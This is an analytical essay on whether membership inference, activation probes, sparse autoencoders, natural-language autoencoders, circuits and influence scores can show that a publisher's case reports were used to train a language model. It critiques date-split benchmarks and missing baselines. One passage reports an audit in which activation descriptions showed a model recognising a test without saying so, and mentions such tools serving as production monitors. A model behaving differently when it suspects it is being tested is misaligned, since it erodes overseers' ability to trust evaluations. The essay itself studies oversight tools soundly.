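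Even the highest membership scores can be weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, from a pool of millions, half of which were members. Of these 1,000 texts, 713 were members and 287 were not, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. The researchers also tried to get the model to reproduce the 713 members. The easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and membership scores did not correlate with how easily a text could be extracted. A high score therefore doesn't indicate that the model can reproduce the text, and failure to extract a text doesn't show that a high score is wrong.

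Those models were small by today's standards. Banaei and colleagues worked with a real training recipe and had an ideal reference model in the original run. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. The basic test identified only 3.8% of the training documents at a false positive rate of 1%, and standardising the scores token by token raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model scored within 0.07 of chance. Most arXiv papers became detectable between four and eight insertions.

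Pooling evidence across documents helped far more. The researchers used pairs of similar documents, with a coin flip deciding which one in each pair went into training. They needed only 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. When they averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC reached 0.990. Replacing the ideal reference with a model trained on the same data in a different order raised the requirement to 14 pairs. When the only reference was the published checkpoint from before the final training stage, they needed 87 pairs.

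So a claim about a dataset can succeed where a claim about any one work in it would fail. The publisher has plenty of reports but can't run such a test. It published all of them, so it has no randomly withheld counterparts to compare them with, and it has no reference model that resembles the suspect one.

### Two results on commercial models

Some researchers report that they can identify texts used to train commercial models, even though nobody outside the company has seen the training data. The credibility of these results depends largely on where the researchers got their non-members, the texts they treat as absent from the training data.

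Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. They split 34 books into paragraphs of about 120 words and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write three paraphrases of each. They showed OpenAI's models all four versions and asked which was word for word from the book. They repeated each question with the answers in all 24 orders, so that a preference for answer A could not distort the result. A book's score was the share of correct answers. For GPT-4o, the AUC on the paywalled text was 0.82.

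Books published before GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff are only suspected members here, and the non-members are books published afterwards, so this is another date split. GPT-4o's result also rests on a small sample of 19 books from 2020 to 2022 and five from 2024. These make 95 pairs of an older and a newer book, and the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the book-level AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. For single paragraphs, the AUC was 0.64.

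Rosenblat and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini to control for the problem with dates. It has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so it should show the effect too if changes in language over time explained the result, but its AUC was 0.56. This check is sensible but not decisive, because a smaller model may also be worse at exploiting differences between older and newer writing. On books that neither model can have seen, GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time and Mini only 57%, against 25% for guessing. A blind baseline on the same books would have helped, as would giving the quiz to an equally capable model that certainly hadn't trained on the older ones.

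I would therefore treat the 82% as a reason to ask OpenAI questions. Even if it is accurate, it would support a claim only about the older books as a group, and would not show which ones OpenAI used or how it got them. The researchers found that all of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but acknowledge that some excerpts could have come from users who pasted them into ChatGPT.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, present a method for models that return only text. They give the model the beginning of a passage, ask for the next word ten times, and count how often the answer matches the real word, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. This roughly estimates each word's probability, and they average the logarithms to approximate the loss. They repeat the procedure with known members placed before the passage,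 then with known non-members, and compare the results. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method caught 22.1% of the members for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.3% for GPT-5-Chat, an average of 42.0%. Taken at face value, that average gives a likelihood ratio of more than 8.

The 120 members and 120 non-members came from WikiMIA-25, a benchmark from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026). Its members are Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are texts about events added between March and September 2025. The two groups are more than eight years apart, and Niu and colleagues report no blind baseline. On the original WikiMIA, which had a similar gap, the blind word counter identified more than twice as many members as this method did on average, at the same false positive rate.

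The added passages make the dates an even bigger concern. In effect, a text scores as a member if the model predicts it better after passages from 2015 and 2016 than after passages from 2025. That could easily happen with any text about 2015, whether or not the model trained on it. In the researchers' experiments with an open model on the original WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.59 without added passages and 0.85 with them. When they used correctly labelled passages of computer code instead, it was 0.57. The method may well work for estimating probabilities that a company hides, but we can learn little from the 42% about how often it would correctly identify a disputed text.

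### Similar texts and reworded texts

Matching the groups does not stop a test from falsely flagging non-members that resemble members. Banaei and colleagues observed such false hits on arXiv papers that were not used in training, and these also affect where an investigator can set the threshold. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 16.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 3.8% for a single threshold. The single threshold probably caught fewer because it had to be strict enough to exclude those arXiv papers, and so missed members from other sources. Setting separate thresholds requires enough known non-members from each source. For a specialist database, that means case reports of the same kind that were not in the training data.

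Other false hits come from text that overlaps with the training data, as with the news articles discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues call this "fuzzy membership" in The Pile, whose training and held-out parts overlap substantially.

Rewording can cause the opposite error, in which a test misses a text that the developer used. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who paraphrases disputed texts before training on them. They fine-tuned models on either the originals or paraphrases, then ran nine membership methods using the originals, including a blind baseline as a control. The other eight methods were generally weaker on the models trained on paraphrases, although those models still gained the useful content of the texts. Some signal survived, especially when fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's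 weights.

These conditions favoured the tests, because the models had been trained three times on a small set of texts. If a developer paraphrased the case reports and mixed them into a much larger training set, the tests would probably detect even less.

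## Do hidden activations and gradients reveal membership better than outputs do?

When member and non-member texts are well matched, a model's activations and gradients have revealed membership only slightly better than its outputs, or no better. An investigator who has the model's weights can use all three, which researchers call white-box access. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), this access makes stronger inference possible, and recent papers report AUCs of 0.99 or higher. Those scores come from comparisons in which the members and non-members also differed in other ways.

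Activations can't contain less information than outputs, because the model computes its outputs from them. Studies of older neural networks have reached different conclusions about whether they contain more information about membership. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, cite a 2019 paper by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, who made their tests much more accurate by combining gradients with activations. They also cite Leino and Fredrikson, who used gradients in 2020 to measure how hard it would be to make a network forget an example. But Alexandre Sablayrolles and others argued in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, the best possible test depends only on the loss, so looking inside the model would add nothing. For language models, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a test that uses only generated text and did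 about as well as the leading white-box tests on existing benchmarks, and sometimes better.

### How a membership probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one property off those numbers. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, built membership probes like this:

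1. Collect texts that were in the model's training data and texts that were not, usually 1,000 of each.
2. Run every text through the model and record the activations after each layer.
3. Average the activations over all the tokens, so that each text has one list of numbers per layer.
4. For each layer, train a small classifier on 80% of the texts to tell members from non-members.
5. Compute its AUC on the other 20%. Do this three times with different samples, average the results, and report the layer with the highest AUC.

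They applied this to Pythia and to GPT-Neo, another open family trained on The Pile. On WikiMIA, the benchmark split by date, the probes reached an AUC of 0.99, but Das and colleagues had already reached 0.987 there without using the model. On a set of books from Project Gutenberg, the probes reached 0.98 and the text-only method 0.964. In both cases, the texts alone explain almost all of the separation.

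The result on arXiv papers from adjacent months looks more impressive, since the probes reached 0.93 and the text-only method only 0.684. The gap of about 0.25 could reflect the model's memory of the papers. It could also arise because activations encode a text's topic, style and approximate date far better than word counts do, which would let a probe detect the same differences between texts more accurately.

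The dates suggest that this happened. The published benchmark contains papers from February and March 2023, but The Pile dates from 2020. Unless Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues changed the months, which they don't mention, neither Pythia nor GPT-Neo can have trained on any of these papers. The "members" would then be non-members too, and the probes would have reached 0.93 without detecting memorization.

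### Results on better-matched texts

The MIMIR benchmark takes both groups from The Pile and comes in several versions. In the best-matched version, a non-member stays in unless more than 80% of its 13-token runs also occur among the members. In the worst-matched version, the limit is 20% of its 7-token runs, so the remaining non-members look much less like members. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report these AUCs for a Pythia model with 12 billion weights:

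| Kind of text | Best output-based test, best-matched | Probe, best-matched | Probe, worst-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.690 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.980 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.800 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.660 |
| Hacker News | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| Computer code | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.930 |

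On the best-matched texts, the probes scored less than 0.04 above the best output-based test for five of the seven kinds of text, and about 0.08 above it for mathematics and code. Even this comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, whereas plain loss, Zlib and Min-K% need no labelled examples. Matching by overlap also leaves other differences, as the word-count results on MIMIR showed.

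The medical papers matter most to our publisher. The probe's AUC on them rises from 0.58 to 0.98 between the two versions, even though the model is the same and only the selection of texts differs.

Reporting only the best layer's score also inflates the result. Even if the activations contained no information about membership, a probe's AUC on a test set of 200 members and 200 non-members would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the results from this model's 36 layers were independent, the best would average about 0.56 in a single run, or about 0.535 after averaging each layer over three runs. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it matters when the reported scores are between 0.57 and 0.60. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, also warn that selecting only the highest score may introduce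 bias. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

### Attention patterns

Averaging the activations discards information about how the model relates one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute weights for how much each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses these attention weights to infer membership, on the theory that attention is concentrated on fewer tokens and more consistent across layers when the model has trained on the text.

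Some of the measurements compare an attention head with the corresponding head in the next layer. Suppose a token's weights on the first three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The centre of its attention, the weighted average position, is 1.7. If the weights in the next layer are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the centre moves to 2.6, a drift of 0.9. Other measurements record how the attention changes when the researchers drop some tokens, replace some, or put an unrelated passage in front. A small classifier learns from these numbers to tell members from non-members. It trains on four fifths of a benchmark and predicts membership for the remaining fifth.

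On 32-token texts from WikiMIA, the average AUC over five models with 6.9 to 66 billion weights was 0.99. The classifier caught 87.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, while ReCaLL, the best of the output-based tests, caught 17.5%. However, WikiMIA's members and non-members are not matched, and Zaree and colleagues report no blind baseline, so these results are weaker evidence that the classifier detects membership than the same scores would be on matched data.

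Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia models on MIMIR. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the AUC averaged 0.87. It was about 1.0 on code and mathematics, 0.97 on medical papers, and between 0.71 and 0.73 on Wikipedia, web pages and Hacker News. They don't specify which version of MIMIR they used, but their loss-based results suggest that the attention results probably come from poorly matched texts. On mathematics, ranking texts by loss gave an AUC of 0.86. In Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues' comparison, plain loss scored 0.485 on the best-matched mathematics texts and 0.921 on the worst-matched. The models differ in size, but that can hardly explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.485.

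The theory behind the method is also unsettled. Zaree and colleagues predict in one place that changing a text should disturb the model's attention more for members, and in another that the disturbance should be greater for non-members. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn a difference in either direction, so a high AUC supports neither prediction.

### Pushing the model away from a text

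Ranjan and colleagues use gradients to change the model slightly and observe how it reacts. They start with a question and an answer, and record three numbers: the loss on the answer's first token, the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities, and the position of the final activations along a randomly chosen direction. They then adjust all the weights once so that the loss goes up:

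new weight = old weight + 0.01 × gradient

This is ordinary training in reverse. They record the same three numbers again and the total distance the activations moved, then restore the original weights. A simple classifier uses all seven numbers to guess whether the question and answer were in the training data.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma 3 4B, using three question-and-answer datasets. Its AUC ranged from 0.90 to above 0.999, against 0.82 to 0.90 for Min-K%. But they had first fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorise them strongly, so we can infer little from these results about a text that appeared once among trillions of tokens.

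Their non-members were either facts from after the model's training period or questions with plausible but wrong answers. Ranjan and colleagues describe them as coming from the same distribution as the members, but a language model processes true and false answers differently. It may have learned from thousands of pages that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, whether or not anyone fine-tuned it on that question. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes that earlier researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The classifier may therefore be separating true answers from false ones, or old facts from new ones.

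The gradient step adds little to the separation. The AUC for Llama on the WikiMIA questions was 0.960 with all seven numbers and 0.950 without the four recorded after the step. The corresponding drops were from 0.999 to 0.991 for Gemma and from nearly 1.0 to 0.988 for GPT-Neo.

### Separating memory from recognition

A probe can succeed because the model has memorised particular texts or because its activations reflect the type of text. To tell these apart, an investigator can run the same texts through a control model, which has similar ability but is known not to have trained on the disputed data. She then trains a new probe on the control's activations, since individual activations don't correspond between separately trained models. If the AUC is 0.90 for the suspect model and 0.88 for the control, nearly all of the separation comes from differences between the texts themselves.

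Neither Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues nor Zaree and colleagues report such a test, although the February and March papers seem to have provided one by accident. Ranjan and colleagues could easily have run their full procedure on the models before fine-tuning, but they give only one example, which asks where the Eiffel Tower is in three different wordings. The gradient step moved the activations along the random direction by about 0.99 in a model trained on the answer and by 0.05 to 0.09 in a model not trained on it. In the main experiment, however, non-members moved further than members on average (0.51 against 0.33 on a normalised scale), so it is hard to see both results as the same signature of memory.

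Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the texts or images. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes pairs of image sets that differ in type but have the same membership status, such as two sets that were both in the training data. A membership test that separates such sets is detecting something other than membership. On the original benchmarks, a classifier given only the images usually did better than the membership tests.

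A blind baseline is informative only if it can detect differences between the texts about as well as the probe can. Word counts are a weak baseline for a probe that uses a model with 12 billion weights. A fairer baseline would use the activations of another large model that had trained on neither group of texts, which amounts to the control-model test. None of the three studies includes such a baseline.

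Testing a probe on new material is another useful check. A probe trained on encyclopedia pages should also work on medical papers if it has learned to detect memorization, but it should fail if it has only learned to recognize old encyclopedia pages. All three studies trained and tested their classifiers within the same benchmark. Zaree and colleagues came closest to a transfer test when they had GPT-2 continue 14,000 short openings from web pages. On the 2,000 continuations that matched the original pages most and least closely, their score had a correlation of 0.48 with the closeness of the match, against 0.32 for the best output-based score. But one of the two successes they show is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having seen that page.

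*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the narrower task of detecting passages that a model has memorised. The paper acknowledges that its probe might have learned differences between kinds of text, so it also tests the probe on memorised and unmemorised samples from the same distribution. This is the right correction, but models don't memorise most of their training data, so a probe for memorised text would miss most members.

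An accuser also needs results at a low false positive rate that was fixed in advance. Zaree and colleagues report such results, while the other two studies mainly report AUCs. Ranjan and colleagues' test sets contained only about 100 non-members each, so misclassifying a single non-member would produce a false positive rate of about 1%.

Braun combined several checks into one procedure to test whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. A model's initial activations encode only which tokens a text contains and where they appear. If a probe can already separate member from non-member texts there, the two groups differ in surface features. Braun therefore measures how much the separation grows in deeper layers and subtracts the growth found in placebo comparisons, which separate texts by surface features. Braun also shuffles the member and non-member labels and retrains the probe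 to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

On four well-matched comparisons from The Pile, this procedure found no sign of membership. It gave no result for a comparison split by date, because the groups were too easy to tell apart by their text alone. It also found none in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the placebo estimate. That estimate was so noisy that the procedure could easily miss a weak trace. Braun concludes that it remains open whether language models have a readable internal sign of familiarity.

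The earlier probe in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and four others, 2024) fits the same pattern. The paper reported an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. Braun notes that on the deliberately trained models, where both groups came from the same dataset, the probe reached only 0.540 when the questions had appeared once and 0.519 when they had appeared twice.

Banaei and colleagues tested only output-based scores, but their pair of models, one trained with the randomly chosen documents and one without, would allow a much better experiment. One could train a probe on each model's activations and compare the two. A probe that clearly beat 0.57, the highest score their tests reached without a reference model, would be real progress. The experiment could also be tried on finished assistants, because 89% of the average effect on the documents' predictability remained after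 the researchers put both models through the official post-training.

### Where would the labelled members come from?

Ibanez-Lissen, Zaree, Ranjan and their colleagues all trained their classifiers on examples labelled as members, but in a dispute the parties disagree about which examples are members. Wu and Cao point out that white-box research often assumes access to the full training data, and that someone with that access doesn't need to infer membership.

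The publisher could train a probe to distinguish texts that almost any developer would have included, such as old Wikipedia pages, from pages written after the cutoff. That would recreate WikiMIA, and the probe would still have to work on case reports. A probe trained on Olmo, whose training data is public, would not help directly either, because Olmo's activations don't correspond to those of the suspect model.

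Another option is to create members by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on chosen texts. Liu, Zhu and their co-authors did this, trained a probe on the copy, and applied it to the original. Their method assumes that fine-tuning and pre-training leave the same kind of trace. Braun calls this assumption substantive and notes that they did not test it.

Braun's procedure needs only suspected members, not known ones, so the publisher could label all its reports as suspected members and train a probe to separate them from reports that the company certainly didn't use. Success on fresh examples would show that the two groups differ, and the control model could show whether the difference is in the texts themselves. But the publisher would again lack comparable unused reports for the second group.

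For a closed model such as ChatGPT, the publisher would also need a court order or the company's consent to see the activations. If a judge is willing to order access to the weights and to a sample of known training texts, the publisher would do better to ask for a search of the training data.

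## Do features, circuits and influence scores show where a model's knowledge came from?

Interpretability researchers study features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts, and circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task. Features and circuits can help show what a model knows and how it uses that knowledge, but many different training sets could have produced the same ones. Some researchers also compute influence scores, which estimate how much training on a given document changed a given output, but a document that the developer never used can get a high score.

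### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to one concept. According to a popular hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular mix of all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

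feature strengths: z = f(W × x + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here W, b, c and the directions d₁ to dₘ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and f is a function that sets most strengths to zero, for example by replacing every negative value with zero. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

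Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 7λ with two active features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Real autoencoders are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features to describe the 2,304 activations in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with roughly 80 to 320 features active at a time.

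The features come without names. To interpret one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, pick out the passages where the feature is strongest, and use a language model to describe what those passages have in common. The researchers then check how well the description predicts where the feature is active in other passages.

### A feature for a book's hero

Suppose an investigator finds a feature that is active whenever a text mentions Harry Potter, even one that only calls him the boy with the scar. The model evidently represents the character. But as in the Leo Osborne example, it could have learned about him from reviews and encyclopedias, so the feature supports only the subject claim.

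A feature for something more obscure, such as the publisher's five-grade severity scale, could support a claim about where the model's knowledge came from. But the publisher could get the same evidence much more easily by asking the model to grade a patient.

The passages that illustrate a feature come from whatever collection the investigator searched, so they can also mislead people who take them for the texts that taught the model the concept. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, points out that such a search can only find what its collection contains. If the publisher searched only its own case reports, those reports would illustrate every feature, even if the company had never trained the model on them.

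### Features that change with the random seed

Many sets of features can reconstruct the same activations, and an autoencoder's starting weights affect which set it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set those weights. It paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another and counted the two as shared if their directions were close enough. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on activations from Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

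The figure was 42% for a smaller autoencoder on a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on that model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in another was for short groups of letters inside longer words. Two expert witnesses using different autoencoders could therefore disagree about whether the same model has a feature for the severity scale, without either making a mistake.

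Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder, and was higher for those trained with the penalty shown above than for a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used the older type and fewer features.

Training a sparse autoencoder on more data makes its features more reproducible, but the usual quality checks don't show how much data is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of activation data and compared their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at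 5 million tokens and very close at 50 million. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features don't closely match those of one trained on more data.

Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction but fall within groups of directions that recur from one seed to the next. The unstable features therefore aren't necessarily noise. The autoencoders seem to divide up the same information in different ways, as in the toy example. An investigator could train several autoencoders and report how many contained the disputed feature.

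A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder would therefore be likely to miss subjects such as rare diseases.

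### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no training data, so nothing found in it can be evidence of training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to predict from the descriptions where the features were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the language model did about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones.

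It did no better than chance in a further control, where the researchers replaced each token with new random numbers every time it occurred. This suggests that the interpretable features in the random networks come from the input text. A given word is rare in that text and always enters the network as the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it even if the network has learned nothing.

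Heap and colleagues did find that features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that is active only on the word "Hogwarts" may therefore show nothing about training. If it is also active on descriptions of the school that don't name it, that is better evidence that the model has learned about the books.

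Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite control, with a trained model and partly random autoencoders. In one version, they let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point during training. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether changing features could edit specific facts, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A convincing description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses.

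Features have also been disappointing as inputs to classifiers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. When investigators could choose feature-based probes as well as the simpler methods, average performance fell slightly under normal conditions and did not improve when data was scarce or badly labelled. This gives little reason to expect membership probes to work better on features than on ordinary activations.

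Some researchers have gone back to studying the model's own neurons, the individual units in each layer. These don't depend on a separately trained autoencoder, so they avoid the problem with random seeds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. But a neuron that responds to a disease is no better than a feature at showing which article the model learned about it from.

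### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe activations in writing, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic, where the researchers work, used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test, even though it had not said so.

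If such a tool's description of a case report named the publisher's database, this would be weak evidence that the company had used the database, because the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. For example, the describing copy could write "from the publisher's database" for every case report on a rare disease. If the other copy learned to turn this phrase into the right activations, the reconstruction would succeed whether or not the company had used the database.

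An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, shows that a tool can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions of them are implausible. Before the main training, the describing copy is normally first trained on Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

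Bazzani and Mossing (2026) write in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that even ordinary descriptions "often contain significant hallucinations". They made the descriptions' claims about the input text substantially more accurate with a short extra phase of training, in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But this method only works for claims that the judge can check against that text, which excludes claims about where the model's training data came from.

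The tool can still reveal information that the model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, another open model, essays and book excerpts, and asked it for the writer's native language or the period when the book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently contain information about a text's origin that the model infers from its style. This could also mislead the publisher, because a description such as "commentary from a specialist medical database" might be correct based on the report's style alone, even if the model was never trained on that report or any other from the database.

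The describing copy may also add its own knowledge to the description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports evidence consistent with this for earlier tools that describe activations. If the copy learned the publisher's name from news stories, it could mention the name without getting it from the activations.

Feng's alternative produces example texts instead of descriptions. A language model learns to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in the original model. Anyone with the original model's weights can test a passage by running it through that model, which makes the passages easier to verify than descriptions. However, the test confirms only that a passage activates the direction. The passages are newly written, not training documents recovered from the weights.

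Anthropic's interpretability team now gives a larger role to tools that translate a model's activations into text. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work, which had proved difficult, to safety research with nearer-term benefits. Translating activations into text was proving tractable. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor can be useful despite false alarms if somebody investigates each alarm. A publisher that offered one of these text descriptions as proof of what a model was trained on would need other evidence to check it.

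### Circuits and the location of memorised text

To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much each of a model's components contributes to its answers on a task. They select the most important components as the circuit, then switch them off and check whether the model does worse on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits found this way are specific to their tasks, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions.

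Circuits built from large components, such as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, used the same components across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. With one widely used method, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. A typical example's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the task as a whole.

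The choice of method also changed which circuit was found. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23. With the more widely used method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A publisher that claimed to have found "the circuit for our severity scale" would have to show that the circuit wasn't involved in everything else the model does.

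Even a perfectly specific circuit would explain only how the model produces an answer. A student who can do long division uses the same steps whether she learned them from a teacher or a library book. Similarly, a circuit for diagnosing a rare disease would not show where the model's knowledge of the disease came from.

If a model stored a memorised passage in one identifiable place, finding it there would amount to finding a copy. Researchers have looked for such places and got conflicting results. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews several attempts. Stoehr and others linked memorised passages to the lower layers, which process the text first, and to one attention head in particular. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest layers. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a memorised paragraph isn't stored at a single point. They found that certain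 tokens in the opening trigger parts of what follows, and the model fills the gaps using its general language ability.

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the lower layers of the Pythia models were the most involved in memorisation. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They could stop the final model from reciting such passages by changing a small set of influential weights, most of them in lower layers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the recitation stopped when they intervened. But it doesn't prove that those weights contained the text, since they might only have helped to retrieve it.

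Finding the weights a model uses to recite a passage adds little to a claim about where the passage came from. The researchers had to know that the model could recite the passage before they could look for those weights, and the recitation is already the better evidence. The weights' location also can't show whether the developer got the passage from the publisher or from someone who had quoted it.

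### Influence scores

Influence scores seem closer to what the publisher wants, because they connect a model's output to particular documents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include them in their survey of interpretability under training-data attribution. The best-known version uses influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to modern neural networks in 2017. They estimate how the loss on an output x would change if the developer removed a document z from the training data and trained again:

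influence of z on x = g(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document z, and g(x) is the same for the output x. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each entry in the overall training gradient changes as each weight changes. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far training on the document moved the weights. Multiplying the result by g(x) gives the effect of that movement on the output. With n documents in the training data, removing z should raise the loss on x by about 1/n times the score. A high positive score means the document made the output more likely.

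For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers don't train large language models that way. A simpler method called TracIn leaves H out and adds up the products of the two gradients at several points during training.

To see what the score does, take a model with just two weights and leave H out. The output is a diagnosis with gradient (2, −1), and the investigator supplies three candidate documents:

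| Document | In the training data? | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article on the disease | Yes | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 |
| Cake recipe | Yes | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0 |
| The publisher's case report | No | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 4 |

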